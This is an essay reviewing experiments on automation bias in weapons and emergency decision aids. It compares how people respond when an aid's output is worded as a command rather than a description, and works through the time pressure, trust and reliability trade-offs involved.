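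The participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI and when the deadline was short. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 69 with the AI compared with 75 without it, and 71 with the short deadline compared with 73 with the long one. Both differences are small, but they are undesirable if the operator is meant to feel responsible for the decision.

Time pressure also increased reliance in a pathology experiment with 28 participants. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far participants moved towards an AI's estimate, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 meaning all the way. The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports 0.49 and 0.55 for what looks like the same experiment, so the two papers probably count as one piece of evidence.

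### Pressure before and after the advice

A person can lack time to study the problem before the advice arrives or to reconsider afterwards. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two separately. The effect of the time beforehand depended on the task. The time afterwards had a clearer effect, as participants followed the AI more when they had longer to make their final decision. They had already given their own answer and tended to stick to it, and changing an answer takes time. However, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, summarise earlier research as finding that more time after the advice reduces blind agreement, so the question is not settled.

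For people who answer before seeing the advice, time pressure after the advice seems to matter more consistently, and it can make them ignore good advice as well as bad. An officer with two seconds to act at close range is unlikely to have an answer ready before the device gives its advice, so the closer comparison is the group in Swaroop's experiment that saw the advice first. The timer raised that group's rate of following bad advice by 18 percentage points, compared with 8 for people who had answered first, so forming a view beforehand seems to offer real protection.

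### Why experts seldom weigh options

The experiments so far gave people a fixed set of answers, but experienced people in emergencies seldom see their situation as a choice among options. In the 1980s, the American psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about hard decisions, and many said they had not compared options. Klein's account of how they decided is called recognition-primed decision making.

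When a fire commander recognizes a familiar kind of fire, they also recall which signs to watch, what to expect next, and the usual response. If there is time, they imagine carrying out that response, and adjust or drop it if they foresee a problem. They consider a second option only if the first one fails. Comparing options side by side would take longer, and an expert usually gains little from it because the first workable idea tends to be good enough.

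Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 US emergency medical workers and likewise attribute experts' speed to patterns learned through experience. Novices can also recognise situations, but they know fewer patterns and notice fewer signs. Hou's team also cites a simulated heart emergency in which stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps but communicated less well and remembered the case less well.

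If armed officers work in the same way, "possible handgun, right hand" is a cue they can fit into a pattern. The command "Fire" supplies a response, which an experienced officer probably has in mind already, though a novice might gain more from it. Because people can still perform rehearsed actions under stress, an officer who has practised firing on command will probably fire when told to, even when too stressed to judge the scene well.

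An officer may mistake a phone held like a pistol for a gun. If the decision aid misclassifies the phone from its camera image too, its command reinforces the officer's mistake.

### Does a command save time?

Response time is the non-decision time plus the time the marker takes to reach a threshold. A command does not make the finger move faster, and the officer has to hear or read it first, so any time it saves must come from gathering evidence for less time.

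Sometimes an aid does work that the person would otherwise have to do. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people trying to identify a hostile ship needed an average of 15.85 steps with an aid and 20.01 without it, and they were more accurate with it. A camera that detects a gun from behind a man could save an officer time in the same way. The message "Gun in his left hand, behind his back" would pass on that discovery without choosing the officer's action.

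If the camera records only what the officer can already see, a command to fire must save time mostly by shortening the officer's own look at the scene. Much of that time is lost if the officer still checks the man's hand before obeying, but skipping the check lets the aid decide whether to shoot. This is an inference from the model, since none of these experiments tested a bare command to shoot.

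The measured time savings from other advice are often small. In Johnson's last study, officers correctly shot armed men 18 milliseconds sooner when the message mentioned a weapon than when it did not (547 against 565 milliseconds). In Swaroop's timed condition, people who saw the advice first were slightly faster than people with no AI (41 seconds per puzzle against 44) and more accurate (0.74 against 0.51).

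The AI alone would have scored 0.70. Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how often they followed bad advice. The half who followed it less often scored higher than the AI, while the other half, under time pressure, did not do significantly better than the AI. This second group had largely let the advice replace their own decisions, but they still did better with it, because hurried people working alone scored much lower than the AI. A command to shoot could likewise improve a hurried officer's decisions if the aid were more accurate than the officer at judging whether a man is about to kill someone, and not only whether he is holding a gun.

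## Why people follow wrong advice from machines

Time pressure only partly explains why people follow bad advice. The participants in Swaroop's experiment often followed the AI's bad recommendations even without a timer. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, since the 1990s, at first mostly in simulated cockpits. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that it can weaken meaningful human control of an AI system, because the person formally in charge favours the system's output even when other information contradicts it.

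### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong alert or instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, an officer might shoot a man holding a phone because a headset displays "fire." In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid gave no alert. If the headset misses a real gun, an officer who has grown used to it pointing out guns may not look at the man's hand.

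The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

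Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid was right 88% of the time, so the students had more or less adopted its accuracy, along with its errors. Whether that is a good result depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the total number of correct responses doesn't show.

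Skitka's group ran a similar experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in crews of two. The crews made as many errors of both kinds as the people working alone. Putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference either.

One explanation is that checking advice takes attention, which people use for other things when they can. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Skitka's students had a continuous joystick task. An officer confronting a suspect has to think about the radio, bystanders and the nearest cover, and could leave the job of watching the suspect's hands to a headset.

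Engineers who study alarms make a related distinction between compliance and reliance. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. Too much compliance produces commission errors, and too much reliance produces omission errors.

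A person can be right to trust a system's alerts and its silence to very different degrees. The camera system in the earlier example catches 99% of guns, but guns are so rare that only about 1% of its alerts are correct. When it gives no alert, the chance that a gun is present is about one in a million. An ideal user would therefore doubt its alerts and trust its silence. In several experiments, however, false alarms made people less willing both to act on alerts and to trust silence, while misses reduced only their trust in silence.

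### A robot that guessed at random

The students in Skitka's study pressed buttons in response to gauges. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put people in charge of a simulated armed drone.

The drone visited 12 places. At each one, the participant saw eight grey aerial images of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a tick, meaning enemy fighters, and four carried a tilde, meaning civilian allies. One of the eight then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the participant answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, a robot partner gave its own view. The participant then answered and rated their confidence again, and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

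The robot agreed with the participant half the time and disagreed the other half, regardless of the correct answer, so its advice was worthless. It introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decisions were theirs. The researchers also tried to make the stakes feel real by showing pictures of children and drone strike damage, and by explaining that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

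In Experiment 1, 135 students worked with a humanoid robot, either life-sized in the room or projected on a screen. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, so the task was hard, but they did much better than guessing. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and accuracy fell to 53.8%. They also reversed 61.9% of the decisions to kill or spare that their first answers implied. The robot's physical presence made no difference.

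Experiment 2 repeated the task online with 423 Americans and three versions of the robot: the projected humanoid, a machine with cameras that talked in the same way, and the same machine explaining the task aloud but then displaying its classifications only in a text box. Across all three versions, participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. If people are right 65% of the time, a robot that contradicts them at random is wrong in about 65% of its disagreements, so deferring to it makes them less accurate.

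| Experiment 2: robot version | Identifications reversed when it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Humanoid, talking | 67.9% |
| Machine, talking | 68.9% |
| Machine, text box only | 65.1% |

Participants still used some judgement. When the robot disagreed with them, they were less likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one, and less likely to abandon "ally" than "enemy". In Experiment 1, those who kept their answer despite the robot's disagreement had started with an average confidence of 66, while those who changed it had started at 49. Changing their answer did not make them more confident, as they ended at 48. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became 16 points more confident, although its agreement carried no information.

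Holbrook and colleagues' best evidence suggests that participants gave way because the robot seemed competent. People who rated it as more intelligent reversed their answers more often, and in Experiment 2 participants rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Switching is sensible for someone who is unsure of an answer and believes the robot is better at the task. Participants' mistake was to believe this, because they never learned whether any answer was right and so had no record of success to base it on. Holbrook and colleagues point out that participants could even have taken the frequent disagreement as a sign that the robot was faulty.

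Holbrook's experiment has limited implications for split-second decisions because participants answered before seeing the advice and had as long as they liked to deliberate. Time pressure therefore can't explain the result. A deadline might make people follow wrong advice more or less often. Hurried people follow more bad advice when they see it before answering, but those who have already answered sometimes stick to their answer when time is short.

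The other feature is the wording, since the robot's statements were phrased as opinions, such as "I still think these are allies", and never as orders. In the text-box version, the output was only "enemy" or "ally", which describes the target without naming an action. People still reversed almost two-thirds of the answers it contradicted. Replacing "fire" with a description therefore does not by itself prevent automation bias, but the experiment included no commands, so it cannot show whether a command would have done worse.

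Settings also differ in whether people can check the machine's advice. Holbrook's participants could not check the robot's answer because the symbol had disappeared and they had only their memory of it. Skitka's participants could check by glancing at a gauge, but often didn't. An analyst reading a score for membership of an armed group is like Holbrook's participants, while an officer who can see the man's hand is more like Skitka's, at least if there is time to look. Holbrook and colleagues emphasize that their task bears no resemblance to real military target identification and was not especially stressful.

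### Does knowing about AI help?

Students and online volunteers may be easier to sway than people who handle weapons for a living. The largest experiment on a military task also used the general public, but it measured how much each person knew about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of the tail. An AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and most participants could change theirs.

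People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with a 25% chance, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People who have never dealt with AI are wary of it, those who have used it a bit are impressed, and those who know it well have seen where it fails.

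This explanation is plausible, but the figures only partly support it. Half the switches open to participants could have been improvements, so switching was not necessarily an error. The differences are modest, and few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Skill at the task mattered about as much. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

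Three years later, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the comparison group in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the AI or analyst was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, while the description made little difference to the comparison group.

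Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference. Their analysis gives little support to the role of AI exposure, because background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and the public remained after adjusting for it. Something else about the cadets, perhaps their motivation or habit of taking such tasks seriously, may account for the gap. The two groups also did the task three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

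Professional experience generally reduces the problem but does not remove it. Wrong advice from a decision aid has made radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately, and the least experienced followed it most. For police officers, the nearest evidence is Johnson's shooting task, in which messages that wrongly reported a weapon led officers to shoot more unarmed men. However, those messages imitated a dispatcher's, and it is not known whether officers would give an algorithm more or less weight.

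### Sharing the responsibility with a machine

People may also follow an aid because it seems to relieve them of some responsibility. Skitka asked students whether the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors of both kinds. In Salatino's study, Belgian cadets and officers also felt slightly less responsible for their simulated drone strikes when an AI advised them.

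These findings are consistent with each other, but neither establishes that feeling less responsible causes errors. Skitka's students filled in the questionnaire after the task, so those who had relied on the aid may just have been describing what they had done. In Salatino's experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on how often participants attacked. The drop in felt responsibility was also small, and on its own it would be a weak reason to change the design of a weapon system.

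The result matters for any arrangement that depends on a person feeling responsible for the shot. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues that choosing how much to automate is a social and ethical decision as well as a technical one. An aid could improve an operator's accuracy while weakening their sense of having made the decision, and a test that measured only accuracy would miss the second effect.

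Organisations can cause the same errors even when the operator has no bias. Kahn and colleagues give the example of standard procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A soldier who then follows a wrong recommendation is obeying the procedure, and whoever wrote the procedure is at fault. This is especially true of commands. If a unit trains its members to fire when the display shows "fire", a soldier who follows a false command is doing what the unit trained them to do, and calling the error automation bias wrongly blames the soldier.

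### When people reject good advice

People also ignore machines that are right. In research from 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm's predictions even though it did better than humans on average, particularly after seeing it make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn cite similar evidence that a single failure heightens distrust of a normally very reliable system.

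In lethal-force decisions, rejecting a machine's correct advice can be as deadly as following its wrong advice. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead.

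Kahn and colleagues' West Point experiment counted 44% of all trials with AI advice as algorithm aversion and 3.9% as automation bias. This may not mean that rejection is the bigger problem, because the 44% probably includes trials in which cadets already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. The advice was right in only about half of the trials, so if the 44% were all rejections, cadets would have turned down roughly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. They had also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

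Frequent false alarms are a better-documented cause. People stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In one series of laboratory experiments, when no more than half the alarms were true, most participants failed to respond to a significant number of them. This happened far less when participants could check whether each alarm was valid. A school employee who has checked hundreds of gun alerts and found a harmless object each time has good reason to look less carefully at the next one, even though it may show a real gun.

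Researchers have also reported that people resist algorithms more on moral questions than on factual ones. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested that resistance by giving 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas, mostly about sacrificing one life to save several. Some participants heard answers from six actors posing as fellow participants. Others heard what they believed was an AI, which gave either a bare answer or an answer with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. On the trials that counted toward the results, all the sources gave answers that most people would reject.

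The AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the unanimous group did, and clearly more than the AI that gave only answers. If this carries over to weapons, adding a justification to "recommend engage" could make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, although designers usually add reasons so that people can catch mistakes. The dilemmas were hypothetical, though, and participants had no facts to check the reasons against.

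People also sometimes follow a machine they have seen fail. In a simulated fire, with real smoke in the corridor, 95% of participants followed a guide robot or stood by it instead of leaving the way they had come in. Some of them had watched it make obvious mistakes on the way to the room. Most said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did. In an unfamiliar emergency, people may trust their own judgement so little that even an adviser they have seen fail seems better.

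How people compare themselves with the aid probably explains much of the conflict between these findings. People follow wrong advice when they are unsure, think the machine is more capable, and have no record of its errors. They reject good advice when they are confident, or when the machine's errors have been frequent and visible. A very accurate aid can therefore leave people less ready for each bad recommendation, although it gives them fewer to follow. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

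On this account, whether users trust an aid too much or too little should depend on how soon they find out that an alert was wrong. People who screen camera alerts see the picture. They get many false alarms and usually recognise them within seconds, so their more likely mistake is to dismiss a real gun. An analyst who approves targets may never learn who was in the building. Holbrook and colleagues note that armies sometimes count the people they kill as combatants unless someone proves otherwise. An aid used under that rule could be wrong for months while its users came to trust it more.

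## Experiments that compare commands with descriptions

To isolate the effect of wording, an experiment has to keep the machine's judgement the same and change only whether people receive it as a command or a description. Much of the research on automation bias does not do this. Holbrook's robot, for example, only described targets. A few experiments in emergency dispatch, aviation and simulated air defence do make this comparison.

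### Medical help or the police

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each written summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and participants could send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. A violent man may attack a medical crew, and a police response may endanger a man who is no threat.

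The summaries described each man as Caucasian or African-American, and some mentioned that he was Muslim. These details varied at random, so the same emergency could involve a white man for one participant and a Black man for another.

One group of participants worked without AI. The other four saw output from either a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model. The biased version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and Adam's team needed only 2,000 short example sentences to train this bias into it. The output was either a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or a flag, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence".

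The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference. If a participant would call the police on 40% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 means the participant would call the police on about 51% of African-American men in the same situations.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American vs. Caucasian men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
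| Clinicians: Muslim men vs. religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American vs. Caucasian men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim men vs. religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

All four ratios for biased recommendations are statistically significant, and none of the others are. Two ratios can be close even when only one is significant, so this alone does not show that recommendations and flags had different effects. A rough comparison using the published confidence intervals suggests a real difference for Muslim men, among both clinicians and non-experts. For African-American men, chance could plausibly explain the difference.

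The evidence is stronger on how much people followed the model overall. Adam and colleagues also estimated how much a suggestion of police help, in either wording, raised the odds that a participant would call the police.

| Model | Clinicians: recommendation / flag | Non-experts: recommendation / flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2.74 / 1.57 | 2.87 / 1.18 |
| Biased | 2.82 / 0.87 | 3.82 / 0.99 |

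For someone who would otherwise call the police 40% of the time, an odds ratio of 2.87 raises that to about 66%, and an odds ratio of 1.18 raises it only to 44%. The smaller ratio is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Non-experts therefore escaped the biased model's influence by paying little attention to flags in general, including those from the unbiased model, so showing them no flags would have protected them about as well.

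Clinicians did better, making some use of the unbiased model's flags and none of the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable to call the police that often. But clinicians who got recommendations from the same biased model had the same chance to notice this, and they followed it anyway. Their professional experience did not significantly reduce its effect.

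The result is striking because the two wordings differed so little. Participants had been told to call the police on men who might turn violent, so a flag for "risk of violence" implied the same choice as a recommendation to call. Those who saw the flag just had to apply the rule themselves, but even this small step seems to have given them a chance to disagree.

The experiment changed more than the wording. When the model favoured medical help, the recommendation groups read explicit advice to send it, while the flag groups saw no message. Some participants in the flag groups may not have treated the blank as the model's opinion. Showing them "low risk of violence" instead would reveal how much of the difference came from the missing message.

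The calls also had no official right answer, so the experiment could not measure accuracy. It measured disparities between groups of men and agreement with the model, which cannot show how many good decisions people missed by ignoring flags. Participants worked online with no stated time limit, and Adam and colleagues discarded responses from anyone who finished the survey in under five minutes. They acknowledge that stating race and religion openly may have put participants on their guard, and that a name, an accent or a photograph might have revealed prejudices that the text did not.

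### Ice on the wing or the tail

Pilots handling an icy aircraft are under more pressure than people reading a call summary. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder published an experiment on such pilots in 2001. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, including Sarter, 2002) describes the experiment as part of a larger project on icing.

Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tail in eight and nowhere in four. Ice on either surface can make it stall, or abruptly lose lift, but the two stalls call for nearly opposite responses. Pilots lower the nose and add power for a wing stall, but they generally pull the nose up and may reduce power for a tail stall. Confusing the two can make the stall worse.

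Nine pilots flew without an aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. The information was right 70% of the time.

Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did the most harm on the command display and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the icing condition. Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. These percentages apparently combine the two displays, so they don't measure the difference between a command and a description.

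Pilots in both groups could catch the errors because the simulator reproduced the shaking that icing causes in the airframe or the controls, which gives a clue to where the ice is. A pilot who reads "tail" can compare it directly with that shaking, while a pilot who reads an instruction to pull up must first work out which diagnosis it implies. Bragg and colleagues cite as an advantage of command displays that pilots don't have to get from diagnosis to action themselves. But pilots would be most likely to notice a mistake at that step, which would explain why wrong commands harmed performance more than wrong descriptions, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

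Sarter's 2001 paper on the experiment concludes that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Sarter's other account, written with Bragg and colleagues, suggests commands for problems that need an immediate response, such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. It suggests status displays when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when the pilot has more time.

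An officer facing a possible gun must decide quickly, and a wrong decision has very severe consequences, so this advice supports both commands and descriptions. One difference between the cases favours descriptions. A pilot can seldom safely do nothing when an aircraft stalls, but an officer who sees a man take an object out of his jacket is very often right not to use lethal force.

### Identifying aircraft and choosing targets

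Two experiments used tasks closer to weapons use. In 1990, William Crocoll and Bruce Coury had 32 people identify aircraft in a simulated air defence task. Each person received status information about the aircraft, a recommendation, both or neither. When the aid was right, the three aided groups performed about equally well, and better than the unaided group. When it was wrong, performance suffered more among people who received recommendations than among those who received only status information. With about eight people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction matches the result of the icing experiment.

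Wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong descriptions, but it is just as important that correct advice helps equally in either form. If people identify aircraft as well from a correct description as from a correct recommendation, the recommendation adds risk without any benefit.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied the form of advice more finely. Eighteen people played a "sensor to shooter" simulation, in which they matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One version of the aid listed information about the possible pairings without ranking them. The other three versions gave a ranked list of every pairing, the best three pairings, or only the best one. The researchers also varied how often the aid was right.

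People made decisions faster with reliable aids. When the more reliable aid made a mistake, all three kinds of advice reduced accuracy more than plain information did. When the aid was less reliable, its mistakes also reduced the accuracy of people who had only information.

A ranked list therefore had much the same weakness as a single answer. This matters for targeting software that offers an officer several ways to strike and is described as leaving the choice to a human. If the software ranks the options, the officer may be choosing from a list in the wrong order. The gap between advice and information also appeared when the aid was usually right, which is the kind of aid an army would be most willing to buy.

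*Compatibility and Consistency in Display-Control Systems* (Andre and Wickens, 1992) tested whether commands are easier to act on than descriptions. People flew a simulated aircraft while responding to between one and four dials. On a status dial, a needle left of centre might mean that something has drifted left and needs moving right, while on a command dial the same needle would mean "move left". People did better with status dials when they had to report aloud what the dials showed, but neither format had an advantage when they had to correct the problem by hand.

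The second result counts against the argument that a command saves time by removing a step, since the saving should appear in manual correction. But moving a control to centre a needle is simple and reversible, and it is harder to get from information to action when deciding whether to shoot someone. Andre and Wickens also found that consistency between displays and controls mattered, perhaps more than the choice of format. By extension, a headset that used the same red box to mean "gun here" in one mode and "shoot" in another could lead to a fatal misreading.

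### How reliable would a command have to be?

These results involve a trade-off between what people gain from correct advice and what they lose from wrong advice. Suppose that correct advice lowers the error rate by g compared with having no aid, and that wrong advice raises it by l. If the aid is right in a fraction r of cases, it reduces errors overall when r × g > (1 − r) × l, which rearranges to

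r > l / (g + l).

In the icing experiment, correct information lowered the stall rate by about 12 percentage points and wrong information raised it by about 59. The aid would have to be right more than 59 / (12 + 59) = 83% of the time to prevent more stalls than it caused, but it was right 70% of the time. The expected stall rate with the aid is therefore 0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% = 39%, compared with 30% for pilots without it. This calculation assumes that correct and wrong information arrived on equally difficult approaches.

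The same reasoning applies to the choice between a command and a description. Let G be the extra errors that a correct command prevents compared with a correct description, and L the extra errors that a wrong command causes compared with a wrong description. The command produces fewer errors when

r > L / (G + L).

In an invented example, correct commands prevent 2 more errors per 100 decisions than correct descriptions, and wrong commands cause 18 more than wrong descriptions. Commands are then the better choice only if the aid is right more than 18 / (2 + 18) = 90% of the time. If correct commands prevent no more errors than correct descriptions, as Crocoll and Coury's results suggest for identifying aircraft, no aid that makes mistakes is reliable enough to justify commands.

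The case for commands therefore depends on showing that they have a real benefit, and the most plausible one is speed. Few of the tasks in these experiments would have revealed it, because an extra half second of thought seldom spoiled a decision, whereas it could in a close-range shooting. A defender of commands can fairly object that most of the experiments were poorly suited to detecting the benefit, but still has to show that it exists and is large enough.

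The reliability in the formula, r, also has to be the share of commands that are right in actual use. In the earlier school example, only about 1% of the detector's alerts were true. If an aid turned those alerts into the command "fire", r for that command would be about 0.01, regardless of the aid's advertised accuracy.

Improving the detector may not solve the problem either. In Rovira's experiment, errors by the more reliable aid harmed performance more when it gave advice than when it gave information, which fits the finding that people check an aid less when it rarely fails. L can therefore rise along with r. In the invented example, suppose a better detector raises r from 0.90 to 0.95, but users trust it so much more that L rises from 18 to 40. The required reliability is then 40 / (2 + 40) = 0.952, just above what the improved aid achieves. The formula also weights all errors equally,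 so the requirement is stricter still if a wrongful shooting is worse than the mistakes that a correct command prevents.

### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. In their scheme, a machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. The degree of automation is higher when the machine does more of these tasks or does one of them more completely. An aid that displays "fire" instead of "possible handgun" has moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

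Because the experiments measured such different things, Onnasch's team compared rankings instead of raw scores, using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. Higher automation correlated with better performance while the machine worked (0.51, from 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34, from nine experiments).

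Both patterns were stronger among the six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, at 0.68 while the machine worked and −0.90 when it failed. The six include the icing, aircraft identification and targeting experiments. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that people who may have to take over from a machine should keep some role in choosing actions. They also scored pilots in the icing experiment as doing better with correct commands than with correct status displays, which is some evidence that G can be above zero.

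The −0.90 is weaker evidence against commands than it looks, because it comes from only two of the six experiments, both from the Berlin laboratory where Onnasch and one of her co-authors worked. It also measures what happens when an aid stops working, rather than when it gives a wrong command. The nearest equivalent for an officer would be a headset that goes blank after months of picking out guns, when the officer is out of practice at watching hands.

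The meta-analysis counted people who followed wrong advice in a separate category, loss of situation awareness, which means a poor grasp of what is going on. Among the eleven experiments with data on it, awareness was worse with more automation in five, unaffected in four and better in two. The overall tau was −0.29, so the evidence on this point leans against higher automation but is inconsistent.

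Participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning, who defend a sceptical view of this research, consider the choice of the 18 studies reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They hold that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not only in degree, and are essentially unpredictable. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that a figure such as 83% from a flight simulator would hold on the street, but it goes too far if it means ignoring experiments whose results agree across cockpits, hotlines and air defence.

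### Wording in recent AI systems

A language model can express the same judgement as a hesitant remark, a firm statement or an order, so designers now have more freedom over wording than the makers of cockpit dials had. Experiments on newer AI have also varied what accompanies a suggestion. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online volunteers on decisions about tutoring, with an AI's suggestion shown as a label alone, with written reasoning, with the relevant text highlighted, or with both.

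When the AI was wrong, people in all these conditions made the same mistake significantly more often than people who had no AI suggestion. With the bare label, expertise helped somewhat: tutors were wrong in 66% of such cases and online volunteers in 76%. The two groups did not differ significantly when the suggestion came with written reasoning alone. None of the conditions involved an order, so the experiment did not test imperative wording. Like Holbrook's results with a text-only robot, it shows that a plain label can mislead people badly.

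Some medical evidence, however, supports recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, clinicians in simulated emergencies diagnosed patients more accurately when an AI gave them both a summary of the information and a recommendation than when they had no AI. A summary alone may not have challenged their first impressions, because people under time pressure often look for evidence that supports what they already think, and they can find it in a neutral summary. A recommendation that contradicts their view is harder to overlook, and in the experiment such conflicts often made clinicians reconsider decisions based on limited information.

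This is the best argument for directive output in these studies, because it concerns the quality of the decision as well as its speed. An officer who is already sure that a man is reaching for a gun might ignore "dark object, 30% handgun". But the benefit comes from reconsidering, which takes time, and a wrong recommendation challenges a correct first impression just as forcefully. A description such as "Phone, not gun" would also challenge the officer's belief directly, without choosing an action. And some of the clinicians made the wrong decision even after receiving a correct recommendation.

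### The missing experiment

| Study | Task | Time limit | Wording compared | Effect of correct advice | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues | Send medical help or police | None stated | Recommendation or flag | Unbiased recommendations influenced everyone; unbiased flags influenced only clinicians | Biased recommendations raised police calls for African-American and Muslim men; biased flags had no significant effect |
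| Sarter and Schroeder | Land an aircraft with ice on it | Set by the flight | Status, command or no aid | Both displays helped | Both did worse than no aid; commands cost most |
| Crocoll and Coury | Identify aircraft | – | Status, recommendation, both or neither | All aids helped about equally | Recommendations cost more than status |
| Rovira and colleagues | Match units to targets | – | Information or three kinds of advice | Faster decisions | Advice cost more than information when the aid was usually right |
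| Andre and Wickens | Respond to dials while flying | – | Status or command | Status better for reporting aloud; no difference for manual correction | – |
| *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* | Diagnose emergency patients | Time-critical cases | Information with or without a recommendation | Information plus recommendation beat no AI | – |
| *AI Knows Best?* | Make tutoring decisions | – | Label, reasoning, highlighting | – | Every format led to more mistakes than no AI |

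None of these experiments tests armed professionals under a real deadline while varying the wording. Other studies come close to meeting the first two conditions. Johnson's police officers had a deadline, but the messages they received only described the man. Salatino's Belgian cadets and officers also had a deadline, but the experiment compared an AI recommendation with no AI rather than with a description.

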